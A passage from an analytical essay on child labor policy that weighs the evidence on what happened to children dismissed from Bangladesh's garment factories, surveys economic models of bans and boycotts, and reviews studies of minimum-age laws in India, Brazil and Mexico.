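A lower estimate is also defensible. If the industry employed 50,000 children in May 1993, as Carriere said, and 25,000 to 30,000 in 1994, as AAFLI said, the number fell by 20,000 to 25,000. It is reasonable to conclude that tens of thousands of children were dismissed. The estimate of 50,000 dismissals may be correct, but it is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, unless the higher estimates of the original workforce are right.

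### What the follow-up visits found

In July 1994 the Department of Labor wrote that nobody had yet done a follow-up study. The tracing must therefore have happened between then and late 1996, when UNICEF was finishing its report. Some of the children had been out of the factories for a year or more by the time anyone looked for them.

Bellamy describes the tracing of dismissed children twice. In the main text, she reports that a study sponsored by international organizations traced some of them, and that some were "found working in more hazardous situations", such as unsafe workshops that paid less, and prostitution. A separate panel on the 1995 memorandum describes "a series of follow-up visits" by UNICEF, the ILO and local organizations. According to the panel, the children had turned to breaking stones, hustling on the streets and prostitution, which UNICEF considered more dangerous and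 exploitative than their factory jobs.

The two passages may describe one exercise or two, but the difference in wording matters more. If some of the traced children were in worse work, the others might have been at home, in similar jobs or even in better ones. The panel leaves out "some", so a reader could easily conclude that the children in general ended up in worse work. The main text is safer to rely on because it claims less and nothing in the panel contradicts it.

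Neither passage gives the number of children traced, explains how the researchers chose them, or compares them with children who kept their factory jobs. Lower pay is mentioned, but without amounts, and there are no findings on health or schooling. None of the more than one hundred endnotes for the report's chapter on child labor is for the tracing study.

The Department's account of where the children went is much milder than UNICEF's and no better supported. It reported what people generally believed before anyone had investigated. The Department also favored international pressure on child labor, so an account in which most of the children found other jobs suited its position. Still, both accounts could be true, since most of the children could have found other garment work while a minority ended up on the streets. Moving from a registered factory to an unregistered workshop could also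 easily have meant lower pay and worse conditions, which would fit UNICEF's description of "unsafe workshops".

AAFLI's 1994 study did not follow dismissed children, but its interviews with children who still had factory jobs are sometimes useful for comparison. Those children typically worked 10 to 14 hours a day, with half of Friday off. A dismissed child's next job would have had to be fairly bad to have worse hours, but stone-crushing and prostitution are clearly worse in other ways.

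UNICEF found that several mothers gave up their own jobs to look after dismissed children. The government of Bangladesh had said that women brought their children to the factories because there was nobody at home to mind them. If this was common, the dismissals would have cost many families two wages. But the same AAFLI study found that very few of the children interviewed had a parent, brother or sister in the same factory. Most had got the job through a friend or a distant relative. UNICEF's cases were probably real but fairly unusual, although a mother could also have worked in a different factory from her child.

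Susan Bissell's *Young Garment Workers in Bangladesh* (2001) draws on two years of research in Dhaka to argue that efforts to end child labor could further violate the rights of women and children if they ignored those rights more broadly. Bissell had earlier managed child labor projects for UNICEF, and in June 1998 the University of Queensland (1998) announced that she had become a senior adviser to the BGMEA. These ties are no reason to reject her argument, but her work is not an independent check on UNICEF or the BGMEA, the two organizations most closely associated with the figure of 50,000.

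Later monitoring did not fill the gap. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor*, an ILO project in Bangladesh tested a system that tracked only former child workers the project had helped. Alam reports that children who lost their jobs before registration began could not join the special schools. A system like this would therefore miss most of the children at the center of the dispute.

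### Boys and girls after dismissal

Alam's interviews are the best account of what dismissal was like for individual children, and they include outcomes that UNICEF's version barely mentions. Moyna told Alam that boys found work again more easily, and pointed out boys from the garment factories who now had jobs in welding and bicycle factories. Girls usually stayed at home, doing housework and looking after younger children. Many married, Alam writes, "simply to ease money problems". Moyna and her grandmother had to depend on relatives.

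Welding is dangerous work for a child, so the boys were not necessarily better off than before, but they still earned wages. Most of the garment children were girls, and if Alam is right about them, the most common result of dismissal may have been unpaid work at home. This is less shocking than prostitution and harder for a visiting researcher to see, but it could still do lasting damage. A girl whose wages had given her some standing in the family now earned nothing, and an early marriage could end any chance of her returning to school.

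A comparison group would also have helped show how dismissal affected marriage. The Department of Labor reported that 10 percent of the girls working in the factories were already married, and some of the dismissed girls would have married young in any case. Dismissal may well have raised the number, as Alam's informants believed, but it isn't possible to tell from the interviews by how much.

Dismissal did not always end paid work in the trade. Shahjahan, a boy with a place in one of the special schools, also worked in a tailoring shop from 9 to 11 a.m. and from 2:30 to 10 p.m. He thought he had the best of both worlds. He spent nine and a half hours a day tailoring, close to the hours AAFLI found in the factories.

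Factory managers could not check ages, so they judged by height. "We didn't make the size," several children told Alam. Tall girls such as Saleha and Sabeena kept their jobs while smaller children lost theirs, and Alam suggests that malnutrition had kept some of the smaller children from growing. If so, the factories tended to dismiss children from the poorest families, who could least afford to lose the wages. The production manager at Captex Garments admitted to occasionally letting a child work if the child was "really in a bad way", but called it dangerous.

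Alam did not choose these children at random, so the interviews can't show how common each child's situation was. He was also plainly angry with the United States, but he included details that don't help his case, such as the boys who found other jobs and Shahjahan's satisfaction with his day. Those details make the interviews more believable as descriptions of individual lives.

### From "some" to "many"

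The claim about prostitution grew within about a year of UNICEF's report. Human Rights Watch's *The Children's Rights Project* (1998) stated that "many ended up on the street in prostitution or crime", citing "subsequent studies" without naming them. It added that none of the discharged children had ended up in school and that the rest were working in worse conditions for less pay.

Taken literally, this statement excludes Moyna, who was living on her relatives' support, and the girls who had married. It also groups prostitution with crime, so "many" could mean many petty thieves and very few children in prostitution. The claim about schooling is more plausible, because half of the children in the 1995 survey had no education and their families had sent them out to earn money. But "none" can only mean none of the children researchers had traced, and Human Rights Watch did not say how many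 children that included.

Krugman and Powell also made stronger claims than UNICEF. They relied on Oxfam, which may have had its own evidence, but neither gave a figure. Krugman said that children were forced into prostitution, which UNICEF had not said. None of these writers claimed that most of the children became prostitutes, and nothing UNICEF published in 1997 supports that claim.

Academic writers repeated the broader claim about worse jobs. *Child labor in Bangladesh* (Rahman, Khanam and Absar, 1999), published in an economics journal, appraised the Harkin Bill and the schooling program together. Khanam cited that article seven years later when she wrote that about 50,000 children lost their jobs and that "these dismissed children" were later found in "more hazardous and exploitative occupations than the garment industry". Her wording again omits the qualifier "some" and closely follows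 UNICEF's panel. Because she co-wrote the article she cited, the two publications are not independent evidence for the claim.

Retelling did not always make the story worse. Alam's summary of the follow-up visits uses much the same words as the panel's, but it mentions only stone-crushing and street hustling, not prostitution. He was a fierce critic of the bill, so he had reason to include it. He doesn't explain the omission, but he may have wanted to spare the children or doubted the claim.

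### What a small sample can show

The follow-up visits are good evidence that dismissal led some children into dangerous work, including prostitution. To show this, researchers only had to find a few such children and learn when they had left the factories. UNICEF, the ILO and local organizations all took part, and they are unlikely to have invented the cases.

The visits can't show what share of the children this happened to. If "some" of 50,000 children ended up in prostitution, as UNICEF put it, that could mean 1,000 children (2 percent) or 10,000 (20 percent). A policy that caused either outcome would have done serious harm, but ten times as many children would have been harmed in the second case.

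It is also hard to guess which way the tracing was biased. Children who broke stones or sold things on the street were easy to find, unlike those who had gone back to their villages, and two thirds of the child workers in the 1991 survey had come from the countryside. Missing the children who went home would make the results look too bleak. But people who run brothels have good reason to hide children from researchers, so the visits could also have missed many of the worst cases.

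A representative study would have needed a list of the dismissed children to sample from, which the factories would have struggled to supply. Some had never given the children time cards, according to the Department of Labor, and owners who denied employing children were unlikely to hand over their names. The researchers would also have had to compare the dismissed children with children of similar age, size and family income who kept their jobs. The smaller and hungrier children were the ones who "didn't make the size", so they would probably have been worse off than the others even if nobody had dismissed them.

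National statistics can't settle the question either. Using government surveys, Khanam reports 5.76 million working children aged 10 to 14 in 1990–91 and 5.68 million in 1995–96. Fifty thousand children are less than 1 percent of that, too few to detect in surveys whose definitions of work kept changing. The official definition of child labor also excluded unpaid housework, so a girl who lost her factory job and then cooked and looked after her brothers at home would no longer have been counted as a child worker.

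## Whether a ban or boycott can increase child labor in theory

In economic models, a ban or boycott can increase child labor, reduce it or end it. The outcome depends mainly on how poor the families are and how much adult wages rise when children stop competing for the same jobs. The models don't establish what happened to the dismissed garment workers, but they indicate that researchers would have needed to measure family poverty and changes in adult wages.

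Most of this work starts from a model by the economists Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van. In *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998), they complained that in this field "prescription has outstripped analysis by a wide margin", and cited the Harkin Bill as one such prescription.

### Two assumptions about families and employers

Basu and Van's "luxury axiom" is that a family sends its children to work only when its other income is very low. In the simplest version, parents send their children to work if they earn less than a subsistence threshold, the income the household needs to meet its basic needs. Parents who earn more keep their children at home or in school. Their "substitution axiom" is that adults can do the work children do. A child may be slower, but an employer cares only about what a given amount of work costs.

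The luxury axiom has decent support. Basu and Van point out that better-off families seldom send their children to work, even in very poor countries, and that in late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, children were less likely to work the more their fathers earned. But several studies have found more child labor in wealthier families, which Fan (2011) tries to explain in *The Luxury Axiom, the Wealth Paradox, and Child Labor*. A likely reason is that families with land have work for their children. The axiom therefore probably fits paid factory work better than work on a family's own farm.

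The substitution axiom is plausible for the garment factories, because an adult can fold shirts as well as a child. According to AAFLI's figures, children there earned a little over half as much as adults, so if pay roughly matched output, they did a little over half as much work.

### When a complete ban helps

In a hypothetical country of 100 families, each family has one parent and one child and needs 100 a week. A child does half as much work as an adult. If all the children work, employers have the equivalent of 150 adult workers and, in this example, pay adults 70 a week and children 35. No parent earns 100, so every child has to work, which keeps labor plentiful and adult pay at 70.

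If none of the children work, employers have only 100 workers to compete for, and they bid the adult wage up to 110. Every parent can then afford to keep their child at home, so labor stays scarce and the wage stays at 110.

Both situations are equilibria, meaning that nobody has a reason to act differently as long as everyone else carries on as before. The country could settle into either one with the same families and factories. A single family can't escape the low-wage equilibrium, because a parent who withdrew one child from work would lose 35 and still earn 70.

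A complete ban on child labor can take all children out of work at once. If the government later repealed it, parents would still keep their children at home because adult wages would be higher. Basu and Van call this a "benign intervention". But with fewer workers the country produces less, and the higher wages come out of profits, which in the model go entirely to the factory owners.

In a poorer country, adults might earn less than 100 even if no children worked. Suppose a parent there earns 50 and a child 25. If a ban raises the parent's wage to 65, the family's income falls from 75 to 65. If the wage rises to 80, the family gains but is still poor. For families that stay below the threshold, a ban helps only if the new adult wage is higher than the old adult and child wages combined. Here the adult wage would have to rise by more than half, or more than double if there were two working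 children for each parent.

The high-wage equilibrium doesn't exist if demand for labor is so sensitive to wages that employers close or move abroad when pay rises slightly. Garment exporters who compete with factories in India and Pakistan may be fairly close to this situation.

Basu and Van tentatively suggest that Britain had only the low-wage equilibrium in the early nineteenth century, both equilibria by the middle of the century, and only the high-wage one by the start of the twentieth. If so, a ban would have been most useful in the middle period. In the early period it would have been hard to enforce and might have made families poorer, and in the last period it would have been unnecessary. The evidence on the garment factories does not show which of these situations Bangladesh was in around 1993.

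The model also leaves out children who have no family to support them. Basu and Van thought a blanket ban that made no provision for these children would almost always hurt them.

### Bans that cover only some employers

The Harkin Bill would have covered only exports, so the argument for a complete ban does not apply to it directly. To study partial bans, Basu and Van divided identical firms into those run by "redheaded" entrepreneurs and those run by "greenheaded" ones, then banned child labor only in the first group.

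If a ban covers few enough firms, adults move to those firms, children move to the others, and all the children keep working at the same wage. In the 100-family example, adults supply two thirds of the labor, so a ban could cover two thirds of the country's firms without taking any child out of work.

If the ban covers more firms than this, the covered firms can't find enough adults. Adult wages rise, and the children move to the remaining firms, where their wages fall. Every child may still work, but for less money. Families gain or lose depending on whether the parent's raise is bigger than the child's loss. The ban works like a complete ban only when it covers nearly every firm.

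Bangladesh's garment factories employed so few of the country's working children that removing those children could hardly have affected adult wages nationally. On this model, the Harkin Bill therefore had almost no chance of moving the country to the high-wage equilibrium.

But the model doesn't predict much harm from so small a ban either, because the swap leaves nobody worse off. Real jobs differ, and follow-up visits found some of the dismissed children breaking stones. Basu and Van mention such reports, citing a 1995 newspaper commentary, but their equations don't explain why the new jobs were worse. They also suggest, without modeling it, that a ban could raise costs in an export industry with thin profits, shrinking the industry and hurting workers' families. This was probably a minor danger for the garment industry, because replacing the children with adults would have cost little,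 but losing the American buyers altogether would have been far worse.

### How a fine or boycott can lengthen a child's working week

Basu (2004) showed that fining firms caught employing children can increase child labor, even though the fine makes children more expensive to employ. Basu also showed that a large enough fine reduces child labor.

Suppose an hour of a child's work is worth 3 to an employer. If the risk of a fine costs the employer 1 per hour, the employer will pay the child no more than 2. A family that depends on the money may respond by having the child work longer. If the risk costs 3 per hour, the employer has nothing left to pay the child, and the job disappears.

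Fines in Bangladesh were too small to have either effect. Even if an owner had a one-in-ten chance each year of paying the maximum fine for employing one child, the fine would have cost about 8 taka a month on average, or 2 percent of a child helper's wage.

A boycott can lower children's wages in much the same way. Basu and Zarghamee (2009), in *Is product boycott a good idea for controlling child labor?*, assume that consumers will still buy goods made by children, but only at a discount. A firm that employs even one child has to sell everything at the lower price, so it might as well employ only children. Each firm therefore employs either only adults or only children. Adults earn what they did before, and children's wages fall in proportion to the discount.

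Take a household that needs 100 a week and has a parent who earns 70. The child has to make up the other 30, which takes 10 hours at 3 an hour. If a boycott cuts the price of goods made by children by a third, the child's wage falls to 2 and earning the same 30 takes 15 hours. In general:

hours of child work = (household's needs − parent's wage) ÷ child's hourly wage

The table continues the example, with the added assumptions that the child can work at most 60 hours a week and that the family stops sending the child to work if the wage falls below 0.25 an hour.

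| Child's hourly wage | Hours the child works | Household's weekly income |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.00 | 15 | 100 |
| 1.00 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 94 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 70 |

A mild boycott increases child labor here, while a severe enough one ends it by making the work no longer worthwhile. The household is then left with 70. Basu and Zarghamee warn that a boycott strong enough to eliminate child labor will not necessarily benefit children. It could benefit them in a country that has both of Basu and Van's equilibria, where it would work like a complete ban.

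The lower wage leads the child to work longer hours only if the parent earns less than the household needs, but not so little that the child already works as much as possible. The family must also be trying to reach a fixed income. If it responded to the lower wage by eating less, the child's hours might not change. Basu and Zarghamee say they chose this "very special" description of family preferences to keep the analysis simple.

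Many of the garment workers probably didn't meet the condition about hours, because their days were already too long for them to work much more. A lower wage would more likely have made their families poorer or led a brother or sister to start working. The children in the follow-up visits had also lost their jobs altogether rather than taken a pay cut. The arithmetic still applies to a child who moves from a factory that pays 3 an hour to a workshop that pays 2, but if the child finds no work at all, the household has only 70.

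The parent's wage matters at least as much as the child's. If the boycott cuts the child's wage to 2 but raises the parent's to 80, the child works 10 hours, as before. If the parent's wage rises to 100, the child doesn't need to work at all. Basu and Zarghamee doubt that a boycott would raise adult wages much. Adults in Pakistan work in every part of the economy, so extra demand for them in a few industries such as carpet-making would barely affect their pay. They admit this is an empirical question.

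Adult wages could also fall. Michalak and Naqvi (2019), in *Child Labor*, note that a boycott might reduce the demand for labor in the exporting country. If the parent's wage fell to 64 and the child's to 2, the child would have to work 18 hours.

A research brief from the Cato Institute extends Basu's model of fines to an economy with two sectors and finds that a ban in one sector can increase child labor in both. The result depends on how easily workers can move between the sectors.

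### Models in which a boycott reduces child labor

Some families with working children are above the threshold. The parents could manage without the child's wage but find it worth having. When that wage falls, they have less reason to give up the child's schooling or free time for it and may withdraw the child from work.

Di Maio and Fabbri (2013), in *Consumer boycott, household heterogeneity, and child labor*, include both kinds of family in one model. They assume that families want more than bare subsistence but also value a child's time away from work. Suppose a family needs 100 a week for subsistence, a full working week for a child is 60 hours, and a boycott cuts the pay for that week from 60 to 40. Their formula implies that a child whose parent earns 120 a week would then work 15 hours instead of 20, while a child whose parent earns 70 would work 52.5 hours instead of 45.

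Some evidence suggests that better pay leads children to work more. Di Maio and Fabbri cite a temporary coffee export boom in Brazil, when child labor rose and schooling fell in the coffee-growing regions. According to the review *From climatic to international shocks* (2024), good economic news may also draw children into work by making their time more valuable.

In Di Maio and Fabbri's model, a boycott can also help some families below the threshold, because it raises adult wages. Firms that employ children become less profitable, so investors move their money to firms that employ only adults. With more machinery, adults produce and earn more. Some parents just below the threshold then earn enough to cut their child's hours.

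How far below the threshold this benefit reaches depends on the values assumed. Suppose that the average parent earns exactly the threshold of 100, a child does half an adult's work, and half of firms' income goes to workers. By their formula, the dividing line is then a parental income of 87.5, so the child of a parent who earns 90 works less after the boycott, and the child of a parent who earns 70 works more. If firms used only labor, as in Basu and Zarghamee's model, the line would be at 100, and the boycott would increase the hours of every child below the threshold who could still work more.

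Families just above the dividing line are worse off even though their children work less, because the lost income outweighs the benefit of the child's extra free time. The poorest families lose in every version of the model. In Di Maio and Fabbri's simulations, child labor falls overall but rises among the children of the poorest parents.

Adult wages also rise only if investors keep their money in the country. If they can move it abroad freely, adult wages don't change, and a boycott again increases child labor in all the families below the threshold. This makes the optimistic result very hard to apply to Bangladesh, because even AAFLI expected a boycott to move the orders to other Asian countries.

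Some economists conclude that governments and consumers should try to raise wages in exporting countries directly. Michalak and Naqvi find that, if a country's supply of capital is fixed, protecting or subsidizing the sector that employs children reduces child labor, because wages rise and fewer families need a child's income. This policy is close to the opposite of the Harkin Bill. Michalak and Naqvi acknowledge that import tariffs also reduce a country's total income.

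*From Boycott to Buycott* (Cassagnard and Espinosa, 2019) compares boycotts with "buycotts", in which consumers reward firms for good practices. In its model, a boycott lowers wages in the exporting country and a buycott raises them. The model is about working conditions in general and has only two competing firms, so it is weak evidence about child labor.

### Foreign standards and domestic politics

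In all these models, the country's own laws stay the same. Foreign pressure might be worthwhile despite some immediate harm if it led the country to adopt and enforce a general ban. It might seem to have this effect because it lowers children's wages, which leaves families with less to lose from a ban.

Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti (2008), in *International Labor Standards and the Political Economy of Child Labor Regulation*, argue that a foreign standard against child labor would usually weaken domestic support for a ban. They argue that the strongest supporters of a ban are unskilled workers who compete with children for jobs but whose own children are in school. A ban would raise these workers' wages without costing them a child's income. If a foreign standard removes children from the export factories, the workers there no longer compete with them and have less reason to campaign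 for a ban.

In their numerical example, two thirds of unskilled parents send their children to school, and these parents make up 52 percent of all adults. This majority supports a ban because it would raise the unskilled wage by 5 percent immediately and by 24 percent in the long run. Once foreign standards are in place, a ban would no longer raise that wage immediately, and every group of adults opposes it.

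That version assumes that children don't compete with adults at all outside the export sector. *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2009) relaxes this assumption. In export factories, children and unskilled adults do the same light work. On farms, adults do the heavy work, such as ploughing, while children weed and look after small animals. When a standard pushes enough children onto farms, their work complements the adults' work. A general ban would then force some adults to take over the light jobs, so unskilled wages would rise by less than without the standard, and might fall.

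They also simulate a country where export industries gradually need more skilled workers, which leads more parents to educate their children. Without foreign interference, a majority of unskilled workers supports a ban by the fifth period, and the country adopts one. If other countries impose standards on its exports in the second period, the country never adopts a ban, and more than 10 percent of children are still working at the end of the simulation.

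However, each period represents a generation, so the standards reduce child labor and raise unskilled wages for three generations before they begin to do damage. A campaigner could reasonably accept that trade-off, given how much else might change in that time.

The effect also disappears if the export sector is small. When enough adults do light work elsewhere, they can trade places with the export sector's children, as in Basu and Van's model, and wages stay the same. Bangladesh probably fits this case because most children there worked outside the garment factories, so the Harkin Bill is unlikely to have weakened support for a general ban in this way.

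Doepke and Zilibotti are open to some outside pressure. In another simulation, a policy equivalent to a 20 percent tax on child labor in every sector brings the ban forward from the fifth period to the third. They suggest that donors could make aid depend on the level of child labor throughout the economy, but acknowledge that family farms and informal workshops would be hard to monitor.

They also assume that workers have enough political power to get a ban passed. Where unions are weak, employers may be able to block a ban even if most workers want it, and foreign pressure could then help. Bangladesh, however, mainly needed to enforce its existing factory law, which is a somewhat different political problem from passing a ban.

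### Which assumptions researchers can measure

Children's wages and hours are the easiest to measure. A survey could have recorded the garment workers' pay and hours in those jobs and in their next ones. Researchers could then have checked whether the children whose pay fell most also worked longest.

The subsistence threshold is much harder to measure. A poverty line is a rough substitute, but families differ in their debts, illnesses and number of dependents. Inferring the threshold from behavior may be better. If children's wages fall and adults' wages don't change, families that increase their children's hours are probably below it, and families that reduce them are probably above it. India's partial ban of 1986 gave economists a chance to try this.

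These results depend most on how adult wages change, which researchers can measure only when a rule removes many children from work. The garment factories dismissed too few children for that, but researchers could still use payroll records to check whether adults replaced them, and investment figures to check whether money moved to other firms or left the country.

The political argument is the hardest to test because researchers can't observe the law that a country would have passed three generations later without foreign pressure. They can, however, ask workers whether they support a ban and compare the answers of those who compete with children and those who don't.

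## What studies of bans and trade changes found

Economists have tested these models mainly on domestic laws, because governments have rarely banned imports over child labor. The best-known test, *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2020), found that after India's 1986 child labor law, children's wages fell relative to adults', and children under the age limit became more likely to work relative to older ones. Studies of laws in Brazil and Mexico found little effect or a reduction in child labor. None of these laws singled out exports, so the studies show how families and employers respond to a ban, but not how they respond when foreign customers threaten to stop buying.

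### What the Indian law covered

The Child Labor (Prohibition and Regulation) Act barred children under 14 from certain occupations and industrial processes, including work in mines, ports and foundries, weaving, construction, car repair, garment production, and the making of matches, soap and hand-rolled cigarettes. The Act did not cover most farm work, and it let families employ their own children in any business. Before the Act, only about 8 percent of working children aged 10 to 13 had jobs that it banned.

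Some of this work was already illegal because India's 1950 constitution barred children under 14 from factories, mines and hazardous jobs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues note in an appendix. The Act made the age limit uniform and set penalties. A first offense carried three months to a year in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, or both. In jobs where children could still work for an outside employer, the Act banned overtime and night work.

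Enforcement was weak. The 2013 draft by Bharadwaj and colleagues cites state figures for 1990 to 1993, when inspectors made 60,717 visits and found 5,060 violations, of which 772 led to convictions. Employers could also bribe inspectors, buy a fake age certificate for 100 rupees, or give adults work to take home for their children. All of this made employing children somewhat more expensive but not impossible. In Basu's model, a ban can increase child labor under those conditions.

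### Comparing children by the ages of their siblings

The study used national surveys from 1983, before the law, and from 1987–88 and 1993–94. Child labor was falling throughout this period. The share of children aged 10 to 13 whose main activity was work fell from 11.6 percent in 1983 to an average of 6.7 percent in the two later surveys. The study therefore tests whether child labor would have fallen faster without the law.

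In their October 2015 draft, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared children under 14 with those aged 14 to 17. They found that the younger group's chance of working rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the older group's, or 22 percent of its starting level. Most of the relative increase was in permitted work, but 0.4 points of it were in the banned occupations.

However, older children were much more likely to work to begin with, so their rate could have fallen by more points as India grew richer, even without the law. When the researchers compared only 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, the estimate was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. They treated the whole comparison between age groups as suggestive.

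The study's preferred method compares children of the same age. Suppose two 11-year-old girls each have a sister who works. One sister is 13 and the other is 15. All of them except the 15-year-old are under the age limit, so the law should reduce the 13-year-old's wage by more than the 15-year-old's. If the families need the money, the girl with the 13-year-old sister is more likely to start work.

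The surveys could not show which siblings would have worked without the law, so the researchers used age as a proxy. They counted a child as affected if she had at least one sibling aged 10 to 13, and compared affected children with all the others before and after 1986. The table gives their estimates from the 2015 draft.

| Main activity | Ages 6–9: share in 1983 | Ages 6–9: change | Ages 10–13: share in 1983 | Ages 10–13: change |
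|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any work except housework | 1.6% | +0.4 points | 11.2% | +0.9 points |
| Work in a banned occupation | 0.1% | none | 0.9% | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Unpaid work | 1.3% | +0.4 points | 7.4% | +0.7 points |
| Paid work | 0.3% | none | 3.8% | +0.2 (not significant) |
| School | 57.6% | −3.1 points | 60.9% | −0.8 points (weak evidence) |
| Unpaid housework | 2.2% | +0.3 points | 12.1% | none |

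Work therefore increased by about 25 percent in relative terms among the younger children and 8 percent among the older ones. Nearly all of the increase was in unpaid work of the kind children do on family farms and in family businesses, which the law exempted. In the 2013 draft, the largest increase was in agriculture.

In the 2015 draft's comparison of people aged 6 to 21, children's wages fell by 7.8 percent relative to those of older workers. Among those aged 10 to 17, the fall was about 4 percent and not statistically significant. Only about 4 percent of that group reported a wage, so the wage evidence comes from a small and unusual part of the workforce.

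Household consumption hardly changed. Spending per person fell by half a percent in affected households, which is within the margin of error, and calories per person did not change. The share of calories from foods other than cereals and similar staples fell by 0.3 percentage points from 29 percent, which suggests a slightly poorer diet.

### How convincing the Indian result is

The sibling comparison is better than the simple one, but much of its result also depends on measuring the change in percentage points rather than as a proportion of the starting level. Among children aged 10 to 13, the share working fell from 10.5 to 6.2 percent in the affected group and from 12.6 to 7.1 percent in the comparison group. The affected group's share fell by 1.2 points less, close to the published estimate of 0.9. But relative to their starting levels, the shares fell by similar amounts, 41 and 44 percent.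 If the affected group's share had also fallen by 44 percent, it would have ended only 0.3 points lower than it did. Unlike the main estimates, these raw averages don't adjust for differences between the families.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain by wages alone. Before the law, about 12 percent of affected children had a working sibling under 14, compared with about 1 percent of other children. If the whole effect came through those siblings, the law raised the chance of working by about 9 points for a child who had one. In 100 such families, an 8 percent wage cut would cost about 8 children's wages, which 9 extra working children would roughly replace. The increase would therefore fit the subsistence model closely if all working children were paid, but only a third had paid jobs. The others mostly did family work, which the law did not touch, so lower wages would account for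 only about a third of the extra work.

The schooling results raise a similar doubt. Among children aged 6 to 9, attendance fell by 3.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group, but work and housework together rose by only 0.7. That rise is too small to explain most of the fall in attendance, and it isn't clear what else would have kept these children at home. India also began a new education policy in 1986. Bharadwaj and colleagues got similar results for work in the states the policy affected least, but schooling may still have changed differently in the two kinds of family for some other reason.

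Comparing states gives a reasonable answer to the general worry that something else was happening at the same time. If the law was responsible, the effect should be larger where the law had more force. The sibling effect was 1.5 points larger in states where more families depended on the banned industries, and 1.4 points larger in states with more inspections. There was no clear effect in the other states. These differences are only weakly significant, and the inspection figures come from 1997 to 2005, but the differences are consistent with the theory, as is the finding that poorer families responded more.

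The researchers also checked the effect of siblings outside the 10-to-13 age range. Siblings under 10 had no effect. The estimate for siblings aged 14 to 17 was 0.5 points, which is not significantly different from zero but also not clearly different from the main result of 0.9.

Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that the law failed to reduce child labor and moderately good evidence that it pushed some children in poor families into work. India still had far fewer child workers after the ban than before it.

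### How the claims changed before publication

The 2013 draft reported that child labor increased after the ban and that families were worse off in their spending, diet and assets. It estimated the sibling effect at 0.8 percentage points, or 5.6 percent, and the fall in relative wages at 4 to 10 percent. It also found that schooling fell by nearly as much as work increased among children aged 10 to 13.

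The published version keeps the main result, but its abstract describes it more carefully, as an increase in the "relative probability" of child employment. It reports a fall in schooling only for younger children, and "no economically meaningful change" in assets or calorie intake. The 2015 draft still called affected households "unambiguously worse off", although the changes it measured were tiny. Anyone who cites the early drafts as proof that the ban made families poorer is relying on a claim the researchers later dropped.

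The effects on children also differed between India and Bangladesh. Indian employers mostly kept employing children but seem to have paid them less, while Bangladeshi garment factories dismissed their child workers. An 8 percent pay cut and the loss of a whole wage could affect a family quite differently. Neither the Indian law nor the Harkin Bill covered farms and family businesses, so children could work there instead.

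### Brazil's higher minimum age

In December 1998 Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16. At the time, 20 percent of the country's 14-year-olds were working. The new rule took effect the day after it passed and did not apply to children who already had jobs. Children who turned 14 just before the change could legally work, while those who turned 14 just after it had to wait two years. The two groups were otherwise almost identical, which made them useful to compare.

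In *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor*, Bargain and Boutin (2021) found that minimum age regulation had no sizable overall effect on child labor in the short run, and they supported this by calculating how large an effect their data could have detected. However, they found that child labor fell by 4 percentage points in states with above-average inspection rates. In India, by contrast, child labor seemed to rise in the states with more inspections.

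*The Short- And Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban* (Piza, Portela Souza and colleagues, 2022) also found no overall effect in Brazil. But among urban boys, paid work fell by 35 percent, and the share who only attended school rose by 10 percent. An earlier study of the same ban, *The Causal Impacts of Child Labor Law in Brazil* (2016), used a different method and found that boys' participation in work fell by 4 percentage points, with no effect on girls.

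Piza and colleagues attribute the difference to where inspectors could go. Almost 80 percent of working 14-year-olds in rural areas were unpaid, and nearly all unpaid children worked for their own households. Among girls with paid jobs in urban areas, more than half were housekeepers in their employers' homes. Inspectors were unlikely to reach either group. This is a sensible reason to look at urban boys separately, although dividing a sample into several groups makes it more likely that an effect will appear in one of them by chance.

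In Brazil, most of the decrease in work among urban boys was in informal jobs, and these boys did not generally move from registered jobs into unregistered ones. This is surprising because, according to a World Bank blog post on the research, a ban enforced only in registered firms could push children into the informal sector, as seemed to have happened in India. Perhaps small employers in Brazil feared being caught, or families took the new age limit as advice.

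At 18, after two years of being free to work, the boys affected by the ban were still almost 20 percent less likely to have a paid job. Eight to fifteen years after the ban began, Piza and colleagues found no significant difference in employment, hourly wages or university attendance. Neither the benefit of extra schooling nor the harm of losing early work experience was measurable in adulthood.

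### Laws without enforcement

Many minimum-age laws seem to have no effect. Edmonds and Shrestha (2012) used household surveys from 59 low-income countries to check whether the share of children working jumps at the legal age, as expected if employers obey the law. Edmonds and Shrestha found no such jump and concluded that enforcement was weak at best, according to the summary by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

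This test could miss some effects. If a poorly enforced law lowers children's wages and pushes more young children into work, as Basu's model allows, there would be more workers just below the age limit, which would make a jump harder to see. Bharadwaj and colleagues use this argument to reconcile the multi-country result with their own. But the simpler explanation, that employers in most of these countries ignored the law, seems more likely.

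Mexico provides a cleaner test because it raised the minimum working age a year before it added new penalties for employers. In June 2014 it changed the age in its constitution from 14 to 15. In June 2015 a labor law set prison terms of one to four years and large fines, and barred most people under 18 from working unless they had finished compulsory schooling. Over the next two years, inspectors made about 245,000 visits and found children under 15 at work in 7,748 cases.

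Kozhaya and Martínez Flores (2022), in *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance*, compared children born in the second half of 2000, who were still 14 when the 2015 labor law took effect, with those born in the first half, who were already 15. An earlier change in 2014 had no significant effect on work. After the 2015 law, the younger group's chance of working fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 16 percent, and its school enrollment rose by 2.2 percentage points.

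Most of the reduction was among children in poorer urban households. If those families had been at the subsistence threshold, the model would predict more work by other family members, but Kozhaya and Martínez Flores found no sign that older siblings took over. Mexico had also been paying poor families since 1997 to keep children in school, which may have made it easier for them to give up a child's wage. Because enrollment rose by almost twice as much as work fell, some of the improvement in schooling probably came from the rule about finishing school rather than the age limit.

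### A law that made child labor legal

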